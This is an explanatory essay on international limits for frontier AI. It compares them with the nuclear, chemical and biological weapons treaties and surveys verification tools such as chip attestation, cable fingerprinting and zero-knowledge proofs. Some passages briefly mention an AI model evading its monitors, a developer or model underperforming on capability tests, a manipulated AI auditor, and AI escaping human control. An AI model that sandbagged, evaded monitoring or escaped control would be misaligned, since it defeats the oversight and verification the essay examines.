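Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes OpenAI's openness, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool. But he objects to basing a limit on it, because loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for solving problems and behaving well.

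Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. Mowshowitz, a commentator who broadly welcomed OpenAI's proposal, had similarly noticed in its data that pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although the models had become far more capable.

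A limit on loss could also change what companies do. Kaplan expects them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be harder to do safely. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that they could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. When the limit rose, the next model might be a much bigger step than anyone had planned for.

The superpowers had a similar experience in the 1970s. Satellites could count launchers but not warheads, and the superpowers' 1972 agreement on offensive missiles limited only launchers. Both sides fitted more warheads to each missile, and their arsenals kept growing. The launcher limit was still worth having, because it stopped one part of the arms race and gave later negotiators something to build on, but it did not limit how much each side could destroy.

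Kaplan would replace the single number with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to check the results. These measures relate more directly to the dangers people worry about, but they are harder to define and leave more room for argument.

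### Who would read the meter?

A measurable limit fills one gap in the red line on self-improvement by replacing "capable of" with something an auditor can test. Most of the other parts remain unsettled. The hardest judgement would shift from whether a model is dangerous to whether a company's safeguards justify the next step. A company with a stronger model ready to train and a rival close behind is badly placed to make that judgement itself.

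Outside assessors have already tried to make one of Kaplan's three measurements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on the missing evidence. A rival company or the Chinese government would still have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR also warns that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

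Limits that are meant to change also need a procedure for changing them. The CWC has one for its lists of chemicals. A change recommended by the Executive Council is approved if no member objects within 90 days; otherwise, the full conference decides. Even so, members took 20 months after the Salisbury attack to agree to list Novichoks. That delay was tolerable because the treaty's general ban applied throughout. OpenAI's proposal sets a numerical limit without a general ban, so only the old limit would apply while companies argued about a new one.

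## Peaceful uses and what states without frontier AI receive

A limit on frontier models would at first restrict a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese. To last, it would also have to cover the many countries without such companies, and their governments would want something in return for promising never to build frontier models. Under the weapons treaties, states that give up the weapon keep a right to the related civil technology, and the countries that already have that technology promise to share it.

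### One promise in three treaties

Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with attention to the needs of developing countries. *BWC Article X* (2025), an interview study from Johns Hopkins University, traces the equivalent clause in the Biological Weapons Convention to a 1971 Soviet-bloc draft that largely copied the nuclear wording. Non-aligned countries then added a duty to cooperate in developing new uses of biology. The clause gave governments that had never considered biological weapons a reason to join.

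Article XI of the CWC has the strongest wording on trade. Members may not keep restrictions on one another that are incompatible with their obligations under the convention, and they must review their existing rules on the chemical trade. The convention also puts pressure on countries that have not joined. Since April 2000, it has barred members from trading the chemicals on its second list with those countries, including some that have ordinary industrial uses.

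None of the three articles specifies how much help is enough, who must provide it or where a member can complain if it receives none.

### What members have received

The nuclear promise is the best funded. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme provides training, equipment and advice to about 150 countries, funded mainly by voluntary contributions of roughly €90 million a year. Much of this work is in fields other than nuclear power. *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon* (Davenport, 2022) mentions food security and public health. In the 1990s, for example, the agency helped Zanzibar eradicate the tsetse fly from its main island by releasing males sterilised with radiation.

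*Nuclear Technical Cooperation* (Ford, 2018), by an American official, presents such help as a benefit that developing countries get from the nonproliferation regime. However, the agency helps its own members whether or not they have joined the NPT. Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, has received assistance for decades.

About 30 countries have nuclear power, and many of them bought their reactors abroad. Suppliers often add conditions that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not contain. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel in return for American nuclear cooperation. It started its first reactor in 2020.

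The OPCW trains chemists and engineers from developing countries and opened a laboratory and training centre near The Hague in 2023. The BWC has no comparable agency. Its members set up a database to match requests for help with offers, and it held 76 requests and 30 offers when the Johns Hopkins team examined it. None of the 48 people the team interviewed between June 2024 and January 2025 could name a partnership the database had produced. Countries looking for help often ask the convention's Geneva office to introduce them to a donor instead, and this has reportedly worked.

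Governments provide a good deal of biological assistance, but much of it goes through the World Health Organization and other bodies. Only 12 member states and the European Union had filed national reports on how they carry out Article X. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence how much assistance the clause has produced, or how much of it governments would have given without the clause.

Poorer countries mostly ask for equipment, technology and stronger laboratories, but donors mostly offer help with preventing misuse and passing national laws. One interviewee called access to biology half of a "grand bargain". Others, mainly from richer countries, said that the BWC is a disarmament treaty and that Article X should serve disarmament.

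### Export controls and sanctions

Supplier countries coordinate their export controls through informal groups, the Nuclear Suppliers Group for nuclear goods and the Australia Group for chemical and biological goods. They argue that they must be able to refuse a sale because the treaties also forbid them to help anyone acquire a weapon. Critics reply that treaty members promised each other the fullest possible exchange, so they should not restrict exports to a fellow member that has accepted the ban.

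Near the end of the CWC negotiations in 1992, members of the Australia Group tried to reassure developing countries. They promised to review their export controls, with the aim of removing them for states that fully complied with the convention. They still coordinate controls on chemical exports.

The disagreement over export controls is narrower than diplomats' speeches suggest. Most people interviewed for *BWC Article X* supported the controls, including some from non-aligned countries. Several thought the controls make cooperation easier, because a supplier can trust a buyer who meets the Australia Group's standards. The main complaint was secrecy, because a buyer who does not know why a supplier refused a licence cannot correct the problem or contest the decision. Some delegations therefore want a BWC body to hear appeals, while opponents say this would let other countries overrule a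 national security decision.

Sanctions cause more bitterness. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela say that American sanctions violate Article X by keeping out medical and biological supplies. Donor countries answer that sanctions normally exempt such goods and that official refusals are rare. Both sides may be right, because a company that fears trouble with the United States may decide not to apply for a licence, and that decision does not appear in the figures on refusals.

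BWC members were still arguing about transf restrictions and cooperation in August 2026. According to CBW Events, they agreed on a paragraph about restrictions on transfers only after rewriting it to recall what earlier conferences had accepted. One of its sub-paragraphs remained open, as did the arrangements for a trust fund to pay for cooperation. The Geneva Protocol, which CBW Events suggests as an alternative forum, has no equivalent of Article X. Moving there would avoid the dispute, but developing countries would lose the only BWC provision that offers them a benefit other than security.

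### Does civil help spread weapons?

The bargain defeats its own purpose if civil assistance leads states to build bombs. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, tested this with data on the IAEA's technical cooperation projects since 1972. They expected some projects to make a weapons programme cheaper and therefore more likely. They found that states which received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle (the production and recycling of reactor fuel) were more likely to seek weapons, and they describe the effect as substantial and statistically significant.

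States so rarely start nuclear weapons programmes that even if fuel-cycle help raised the risk a lot, it would still be fairly small. If 12 out of 130 states started one over 30 years, for example, the risk for each state would be about 0.3% a year, or 6% over 20 years. If fuel-cycle help doubled the yearly risk, the 20-year figure would rise to about 12%. With so few cases, reclassifying two or three countries could also change an estimate noticeably.

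The direction of cause and effect is uncertain too. A government already thinking about a bomb has good reason to ask for fuel-cycle projects, so its ambitions may have prompted the request. The finding is also no reason to stop helping cancer clinics or releasing sterile flies.

Other researchers had reached more reassuring conclusions about civil programmes. Hymans (2011) argued that international cooperation often slows a developing country's progress towards a bomb. In Yugoslavia, his main case, foreign contacts gave scientists more freedom to pursue their own interests and to take their skills abroad. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that the technical help a civil programme gives a weapons effort is offset because the programme attracts foreign scrutiny and a country that depends on imported fuel has more to lose from sanctions. Much of this protection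 exists because governments feared that civil programmes would spread weapons and acted to prevent it.

These findings can be reconciled because Brown and Kaplow studied the decision to seek a weapon, while Hymans studied the ability to build one. Fuel-cycle help could tempt more governments to try even if inspections, sanctions and the emigration of scientists stop most of them from succeeding.

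For AI, it is useful to distinguish sharing a service from sharing the means of producing it. Suppose a health ministry wants a model to read X-rays. A foreign company could give it a cheap account and close it within minutes if the government broke an agreement. Time on chips in a foreign data centre would be almost as easy to withdraw. Chips on the ministry's own premises would be much harder to recover, and nobody could take back a copy of the model. The more independence a form of sharing gives the recipient, the more it resembles help with the nuclear fuel cycle.

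### What the AI proposals offer

Scher and colleagues modelled the preamble of their draft superintelligence agreement on the NPT's, including the idea that members should share in the benefits that remain safe. Member countries could keep running existing models on supervised chips, train small models without permission, and continue research on particular applications, such as drug discovery. They could also buy AI chips with a presumption of approval, while non-members would face a presumption of refusal. The CWC similarly restricts non-members' access to the chemicals on its Schedule 2.

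This is a substantial offer to a country that can afford chips at about $30,000 each, the 2025 price implied by the draft's figures. A poorer country would gain little from permission to buy them. Under the draft, the American–Chinese council could also limit the world's yearly production of AI chips to replacements and "modest expansion", so a country with few chips today could find it hard to catch up even in permitted uses. It would at least pay nothing towards the regular budget, which the council members would fund.

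*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes more generous terms. The countries that gain most from frontier AI would have to help pay for sharing its benefits, especially with members in the Global South. Recipients could choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. They would also help design the package from the start. O'Keefe presents these benefits as compensation for accepting safety rules and export controls.

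O'Keefe also says the main danger is that a state might accept chips or models, then leave the agreement and keep them. A government that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of further supplies, but neither penalty would reverse earlier transfers. He acknowledges that some people in developing countries think the IAEA's programmes have fallen short, and that nobody yet knows what a fair scheme would look like. He also leaves open how to fund one.

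Research on sharing the benefits of AI grew in 2025. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis), a report from the research centre GovAI, distinguishes three approaches: sharing the resources needed for AI, sharing access to finished systems and sharing profits. Its reasons for sharing include economic development and technological self-determination. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) mentions the Windfall Clause as an example of profit sharing. Under this proposal, AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits.

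*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats sharing as a way to attract states without frontier AI. It also describes a harsher incentive, in which members would restrict trade in AI products with countries that lacked a safety certificate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would similarly let only countries with certified regulation import advanced chips. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes training, shared knowledge and resources for developing countries. It models this assistance on the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization, and its monitoring on the IAEA.

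| Proposal | What it offers states without frontier AI |
|---|---|
| The red-lines call, the superintelligence statement and the July 2026 employees' letter | Nothing except the safety that limits might bring |
| Scher and colleagues | Access to chips and existing models, under supervision; no seat on the council at first |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Access to advanced chips, if their regulation passes |
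| *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* | Training, knowledge and resources |
| O'Keefe | Access, compute or cash, and a part in designing the terms |

A vote is the rarest offer. The IAEA gives developing countries more, since they hold many of the seats on its Board.

### Is benefit sharing missing?

Some writers on AI governance have considered the peaceful-uses bargain. In 2023, Ho and colleagues described four possible institutions, including one to spread AI's benefits, and Law and Ho examined the IAEA's double task the same year. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* lists benefit sharing as one of seven building blocks of an international regime. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) cites Ho and colleagues, the GovAI report, and research on whether donors' motives affect how well aid works.

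The criticism is valid for the short public appeals, although a few sentences can hardly contain an aid programme. It is also partly valid for the detailed nonproliferation plans, which mostly offer permission to buy. That is closer to relaxing an export control than to the active help developing countries want under Article X.

Governments have meanwhile been deciding for themselves which countries get access. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have let close American allies buy advanced chips fairly freely but limited sales to most other countries. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the rule as an attempt to control the technology, promote American products and gain leverage in deals with other countries. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, two days before it was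 due to take effect, saying it would have stifled innovation (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026).

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that would promote technology sharing. The same month CNAS (2025) urged the United States to draw Brazil and India closer through tailored partnerships, and to support data centres in the Gulf, with safeguards to protect America's lead in computing power. Countries without frontier AI can use this rivalry to get better terms. But such help depends on one side's goodwill, and may stop when relations sour or a new president takes office. Unlike the market, a treaty could offer them a supply that no single government can cut off.

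An AI treaty would need more precise wording than the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Diplomats have argued over the BWC's phrase "fullest possible exchange" for half a century because nobody can measure it. An AI treaty could set a yearly amount of computing time, name the countries that pay for it, and require suppliers to explain any refused sale to a confidential panel. Rich countries would resist a fixed bill, and they would probably resist the panel, as they have in Geneva.

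### Who can contest a finding

States without frontier AI would also have to accept monitoring. In 2026 a team at a hackathon on AI safety in the Global South studied how arms-control agreements divide power between those who monitor and those they monitor. One member coded 128 agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre's database for three features: the authority to inspect, the burden of reporting and compliance, and the ability to challenge a finding. Across the agreements, the authority to inspect and the burden increased almost together, but the ability to challenge findings did not increase as much.

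For example, a sensor at a data centre in Kenya might record a pattern that looks like forbidden training, while the operator says it came from a weather simulation. If Kenya can have an independent laboratory examine the recording, it may be able to clear itself without revealing anything else. Otherwise it must open the whole site or leave the accusation unanswered.

Part of the team's result is unsurprising, because an inspection right for one party is a duty for another, so the first two features would rise together in almost any set of treaties. The third result is more informative, but it depends on how the coding scores a right of appeal against a right of entry, which have no common unit. The coding also records whether a mechanism exists but not which countries it affects. The NPT looks fairly mild on these measures, although it requires inspections only of states without nuclear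 weapons. The team recognised this limit and added two questions that needed judgement: whether a regime rests on consent, and whether a state can leave without losing everything.

The team also found that strict verification is unusual. Chennery and colleagues, who used the same centre's data, found that international bodies carried out only 21% of the verification mechanisms they counted, but 9 of the 13 that involved a challenge. This is more encouraging for small countries, which can seldom send their own inspectors and will usually need such a body if they suspect a powerful state. The hackathon team warned, however, that wide membership tends to bring more consultation and weaker inspection, so an "IAEA for AI" could consult most countries without giving them much power.

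### India's refusal of the NPT

The hackathon project led one of its members to argue that an unequal regime is unstable as well as unfair. If a treaty exempts powerful states and the forbidden technology brings status, other states learn that they would gain more by acquiring it than by complying.

India refused to sign the NPT in 1968, calling it discriminatory because five states could keep their weapons while everyone else accepted inspections. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. It tested weapons openly in 1998. Ten years later, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main restrictions, so India could buy reactors and uranium without joining the treaty or giving up its bombs.

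India eventually benefited from refusing to join the treaty, but only after more than three decades with little access to foreign nuclear technology. Suppliers had set up their group in response to its 1974 explosion. The treaty's inequality was only one of India's motives for refusing. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, and a fairer treaty would not have removed that threat.

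Most other states joined the NPT despite the same inequality. Argentina and Brazil also denounced the treaty as discriminatory, but Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The treaty has lasted more than half a century and has nearly universal membership. An unequal bargain can evidently survive if most members still gain security, trade or help from it, but it is in danger when a capable state feels threatened and expects to be forgiven later.

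The same team member thinks AI changes the incentives. A country can keep a nuclear weapon to itself and feel safer. But if it builds an AI system that escapes human control, it endangers itself along with everyone else, so leaving an agreement would not protect it.

This is a good reason for states to cooperate, but it applies only to dangers that everyone shares and only to governments that believe in them. A government might still leave an agreement for economic growth or a military advantage, because it would keep those gains while much of the danger fell on others. It would be especially likely to leave if it thought its own engineers could keep control of the AI.

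A shared danger also gives powerful states a reason to use pressure instead of offering benefits. Finke (2026) assumes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the important risks threaten all of humanity, so he expects members to press outsiders to sign. He also shows why outsiders would have some leverage. Members might want to withdraw if a non-member that had been far behind obtained enough chips to train a model at the agreement's limit, so he recommends a notice period of only four months, which would let them leave in time to stay ahead. One wealthy country that found the terms insulting could therefore bring down the whole agreement.

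The draft by Scher and colleagues would be fairer than the NPT because its bans on training certain models would apply to the United States and China as well as everyone else, and both would have to admit inspectors. But it would be less fair in that these two countries would control its council and could rewrite its rules, a power the NPT does not give its five nuclear-weapon states.

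## What AI researchers added to verification

A government that accepts monitoring in exchange for chips or computing time needs to show that it has kept its promise without exposing everything else in its data centres. AI researchers have done much of their most original work on this problem. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), written by scientific advisers, lists claims that one party might have to prove to another without revealing proprietary information. These include claims about the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests and the amount of computing power used.

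Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of governing AI through its hardware. The ones ready for use were mostly monitoring and administrative controls, while those that a treaty would need most were the least developed. By late 2026 the main ideas had reached these stages:

| Idea | In use | Tested | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that sign a record of their work | Cloud services that prove which software is running | Research systems on single AI chips | Records of a whole frontier training run that a rival would trust |
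| Proofs that keep the data hidden | None under any treaty | Proofs of single model outputs; a device for comparing nuclear components | Routine proofs for frontier training |
| Control through chip suppliers | Export controls and analysis of trade data | Parts of the technology for locating chips | Remote off-switches |
| Inspections that start automatically | None for AI | Detectors for hidden training | Visits triggered by unusual computing |
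| Rules that tighten with capability | Companies' own rules | Safety tests of models | Treaty duties tied to test results |

### Chips that sign their own records

Attestation means that a chip or its software produces a tamper-evident record of what the chip has done. Nvidia's H100 can already attest to the software it loads. In outline:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and publishes a certificate that lets others recognise signatures made with that key.
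2. When the chip starts, it accepts only basic software that the manufacturer has signed. It then computes a hash of the program it is about to run. A hash is a short string that works like a fingerprint, because changing one character of the program produces a completely different hash.
3. The verifier sends a random number. The chip signs this number together with the hash, so the operator cannot reuse an old answer.
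4. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate, and the hash against a list of approved programs.

The verifier never sees the program's data. Companies already sell this as a privacy feature that assures customers the provider cannot read their prompts. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) mentions a Microsoft service and similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic. But the technology is not yet practical for large-scale training or for running the biggest models, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May 2026. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) adds that a regulator needs evidence of what an AI agent can do, as well as proof that it runs on verified hardware.

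Verifying a treaty would require a record of the computation itself. Ansari describes a proposal in which the chip's software would regularly save a snapshot of the model during training and compute its hash. Inspectors could later repeat a stretch of the training and check whether one snapshot led to the next. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a device that would check compliance with the rules on the spot. It might report only that a set of chips had complied up to a certain date. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

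The nearest treaty precedents for chip attestation are the seals and cameras that the IAEA uses in nuclear plants. Its electronic seals send light through a fibre-optic loop and record when anyone opens the loop, and its newer cameras sign their images digitally. Chip attestation would extend this kind of signed, tamper-evident record from objects that should stay where they are, such as a cask of spent fuel, to a continuous activity.

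The IAEA also chooses and checks its own seals, whereas a chip's attestation relies on the company that designed the chip, which for most advanced AI chips is American. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied. China would be very unlikely to accept Nvidia's signature as proof that the United States was keeping a treaty.

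Ansari argues that governments should not demand tamper-proof chips. A state could open and alter a few of its own chips in a laboratory, but altering thousands would be implausibly expensive, and inspectors could find traces of the work. The IAEA relies on the same kind of assurance. This approach works well against cheating by a chip's owner but less well against cheating by its maker, since a flaw introduced at the factory would be in every chip. Participants at the AViD workshop thought that attestations from inside an adversary's data centre would probably not be enough on their own.

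### Checking the cables instead

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to avoid having to decide whose chips to trust. They would put a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would hash each message and send the verifier only the hashes. A passive splitter in the optical fibre would give the operator a copy of everything the verifier received, so that the device could not be used to smuggle out secrets.

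The operator would keep the original messages. Later, the verifier would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to put the matching messages into a sealed facility. Computers there would repeat the work and report only whether the results agreed. The chance of catching a false record is:

1 − (1 − share of records that are false)^(number of checks)

If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding at least one, however large the data centre is.

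Repeating the work is hard because AI chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. At the AViD workshop, a Harvard researcher presented a prototype that addresses this problem. The device for the cables was still a design when Cankaya and colleagues described it in June 2026, but they expected a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

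The device would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out of the site, but it would not stop the training itself. Guards would also have to keep anyone from carrying the model out on a disk. The scheme resembles the American checks at the gate of the Votkinsk missile factory, which also monitored what left the site. Hashes and random sampling make the old method practical for a site that sends out millions of messages a second.

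### Proving a claim without showing the data

Arms controllers were working on minimal disclosure before frontier AI was a concern. In 1978 the United States considered letting the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Reports on the silos would have carried digital signatures, but Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, found that such signatures could also carry hidden messages. Ten hidden bits could have identified a silo, since 2^10 is 1,024. The part of Cankaya and colleagues' device that removes hidden messages draws on research that Simmons began.

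A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers invented such proofs in the 1980s, and in 2014 researchers at Princeton adapted the idea to nuclear warheads. Their method compares a warhead due for dismantlement with one that inspectors know is genuine.

Suppose about 600 neutrons pass through a genuine warhead at a certain point. The host secretly loads two detectors with 400 counts each, and inspectors randomly assign one detector to each of two warheads. If both warheads are genuine, both detectors end at about 1,000, and the inspectors never learn the 600 figure. A fake that let 700 neutrons through would produce 1,100. The host could load one detector with 300 counts to suit the fake, but that detector would have a 50% chance of going behind the wrong warhead, and repeated tests would soon expose the trick.

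*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) addresses another part of the problem, which is that inspectors must be able to trust the measuring equipment. Nobody can rule out hidden functions in a digital chip with millions of microscopic parts, so the team built a device from about 500 simple components, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. Only 15 of them ever carry the raw, sensitive signal. A row of lights displays the neutron count, and a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness masks what the count would reveal about the weapon.

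At a US national laboratory, the device distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium (standing in for a genuine weapon component) from plates of depleted uranium (standing in for a fake). Kowitt and colleagues have not tested it on a real warhead or settled how the two sides would certify the parts. AI chips, which have billions of transistors, cannot be simplified in a comparable way, so AI researchers have to keep the complicated hardware separate from the few components that both sides trust.

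For AI, the proof concerns a computation. Much of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a developer says that A × B = C. The verifier can pick a random column of numbers, r, and test whether:

A × (B × r) = C × r

For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes 10^12 small multiplications, while this test takes 3 × 10^8. If r is drawn from a large enough range, a wrong answer would almost certainly fail. A zero-knowledge proof performs similar tests on numbers that the developer has fixed in advance, so the verifier learns that the equation holds without learning the numbers.

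*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that can prove that a particular model produced an output, or that each step of a training run used the declared data. Another kind of proof, which would be especially useful to an inspectorate, shows that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor has chosen. The computation it requires doesn't grow with the length of the training run. Producing the proofs has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model, though the gap is closing. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a method that takes milliseconds where earlier ones took minutes, but the method only works for running finished models.

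Many inspection questions are too vague to express as an equation. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes to seal an AI auditor in a protected part of a computer, where it would read private data or code, answer true-or-false questions and sign the answers. In 2025 Scher and Thiergart estimated that AI systems able to do such work were one to four years away. They warned that such an auditor might be untrustworthy or manipulated. But the two sides could erase its memory after each visit, which no treaty has been able to do with human inspectors who have seen secrets.

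Daley mentions recent work on minimal disclosure that demonstrated a way to measure and reduce leaks in six limited verification tasks. This is useful because it lets engineers test what inspectors might learn. But Daley says the work does not show that a whole inspection system could keep permitted findings separate from secrets when the opponent is a state.

Small leaks of information add up. A true-or-false answer reveals at most one bit, but 20 answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. Daley points out that even a regular report that everything is in order may reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments. *Agentic Witnessing* therefore limits the number of questions. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, shows that a limit may not be enough, because the amount of information that leaks does not determine how much harm it does. A rival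 could learn from a single bit whether a country's new model can break into a particular weapons system.

### Control through the chip supply chain

Supplier controls are the least original of these ideas. In 1974 a group of nuclear exporters published a "trigger list" of goods that required IAEA safeguards when sold to a state outside the NPT. Proposals to sell AI chips only to countries that accept monitoring follow the same principle, and American export controls on chips already restrict who can buy them.

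Nuclear suppliers found it hard to keep control of their technology. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch contractor, copied designs for uranium centrifuges and then bought parts for them from European firms. His network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying Malaysian-made centrifuge parts to Libya. The controls slowed the spread of the technology but also encouraged buyers to find or create other suppliers.

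Chip controls face the same problem. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen factories could make fairly advanced chips in 2023. That small number is an advantage for now, but traders have already moved restricted chips through third countries. Ansari also cites a study which found that very strict export controls can speed up a rival's own innovation. The best verification hardware might therefore be ready only after the supply chain has spread beyond the control of the countries that want to use that hardware.

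What AI researchers have added is control after the sale. A uranium supplier can stop sending fuel, but it cannot ask a centrifuge where it is. A chip can answer a signed message from a server at a known location, and the time it takes limits how far away it can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × time for the round trip ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 km from that server. A slow answer is only weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because internet traffic also causes delays. Ansari reports an estimate that a worldwide network of such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

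Some designs would also make a chip depend on a licence that its controllers must keep renewing. If the licence lapsed, the chip would stop or slow to about 1% of its normal speed. No weapons inspectorate has had a comparable power over the plants it monitors. Ansari thinks many states will find it unacceptable to give one country this power. A variant would require several governments to approve a large training run, just as two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile. Nobody has built a prototype of this variant, and its designers would still have to decide what happens if one government does not reply.

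### Inspections that start without an accusation

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual computing activity to automatically trigger some AI inspections. Nuclear and chemical inspectors already make routine visits without an accusation against the host, but those visits are to declared sites. The IAEA can also request a special inspection on its own initiative, as it did unsuccessfully in North Korea.

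The test-ban treaty comes closer to the AI proposal. Its sensors detect suspicious tremors automatically, but even once the treaty is in force, an inspection will require a member's request and the votes of 30 of the 51 states on its Executive Council. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would have an alarm trigger an inspection directly, which is new and is more a political change than a technical one.

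False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose that an agency watches 200 data centres, and its sensors give a false alarm at each site on 1% of days:

200 × 365 × 0.01 = 730 false alarms a year

No inspectorate could make 730 surprise visits a year. Waiting for two independent sensors to raise the alarm on the same day would cut false alarms to about seven a year, but inspectors would also miss more real violations. Operators could try to stay below the limit by spreading a training run over several sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

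An alarm does not show what caused it. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, notes that a mismatch in the records might come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed one bit in a chip. If inspectors excuse every mismatch as a fault, cheaters can easily use the same excuse, but if they treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of steps that ends in a finding of either error or malice. A sensible first step would be to demand the records behind the alarm, with a visit only if those did not settle the matter. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave it to later work to set the triggers.

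### Rules that tighten when a capability appears

Some AI companies already change their rules when a model becomes more capable. In early 2026, Anthropic did not release its Mythos model to the public because the model had found thousands of serious software flaws and the company feared that criminals would use it for cyberattacks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that governments could make similar rules binding, for example by agreeing that every model must reach minimum scores on certain safety tests. Attestation could prove which tests a developer ran, when in training it ran them, and what the results were.

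States mostly adapt weapons treaties through conferences, such as the NPT's five-yearly reviews, the last three of which failed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say AI capabilities change on cycles of six to 24 months, so two to ten cycles would fit between one NPT review and the next, whereas an automatic rule would not have to wait for diplomats to meet.

But arms control has had automatic rules for a long time. The 1936 naval treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or another major naval power did not join by April 1937. Japan did not join, and the limit rose. A closer precedent is the IAEA's small quantities protocol, which exempts states with very little nuclear material from most safeguards procedures. The exemption ends when a state's holdings exceed certain amounts or, under the current version, when it decides to build a nuclear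 facility. In 2024, Saudi Arabia asked to give up its protocol as it prepared to start its first research reactor.

The IAEA's trigger is easy to check because inspectors can weigh uranium and see a reactor under construction. An AI trigger would depend on a test, and, as with perplexity, a developer could make a model do badly on it. Attestation would prove that the score was genuine but not that it reflected the model's full ability. The test would also come after the capability existed, when someone might already have copied the model. Governments would have to accept duties without knowing when those duties would apply or how much they would cost. The EU's AI Act avoids such a commitment. As Ansari notes, it lets officials update the compute threshold but contains no formula for adjusting it automatically.

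### After the alarm

None of these methods determines what should happen to a violator. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, leaves open how governments should respond to a detected breach and what response would deter one. Daley adds that detecting a forbidden model only after a developer has trained and copied it provides information but no advance warning. He wants checks during training, a rapid procedure for challenges, and penalties that escalate gradually, such as extra inspections followed by a loss of market access.

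Cankaya relies on a simple condition for deterrence:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

Suppose that cheating is worth 100 units and inspectors have a 96% chance of detecting it. A penalty of about 104 units would be enough to deter it. But if a veto or political caution means that only one detected case in ten leads to a penalty, the penalty has to exceed 1,040 units. Even perfect sensors would reduce that figure only to 1,000. Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration in 1992, but they too could not ensure that a penalty would follow.

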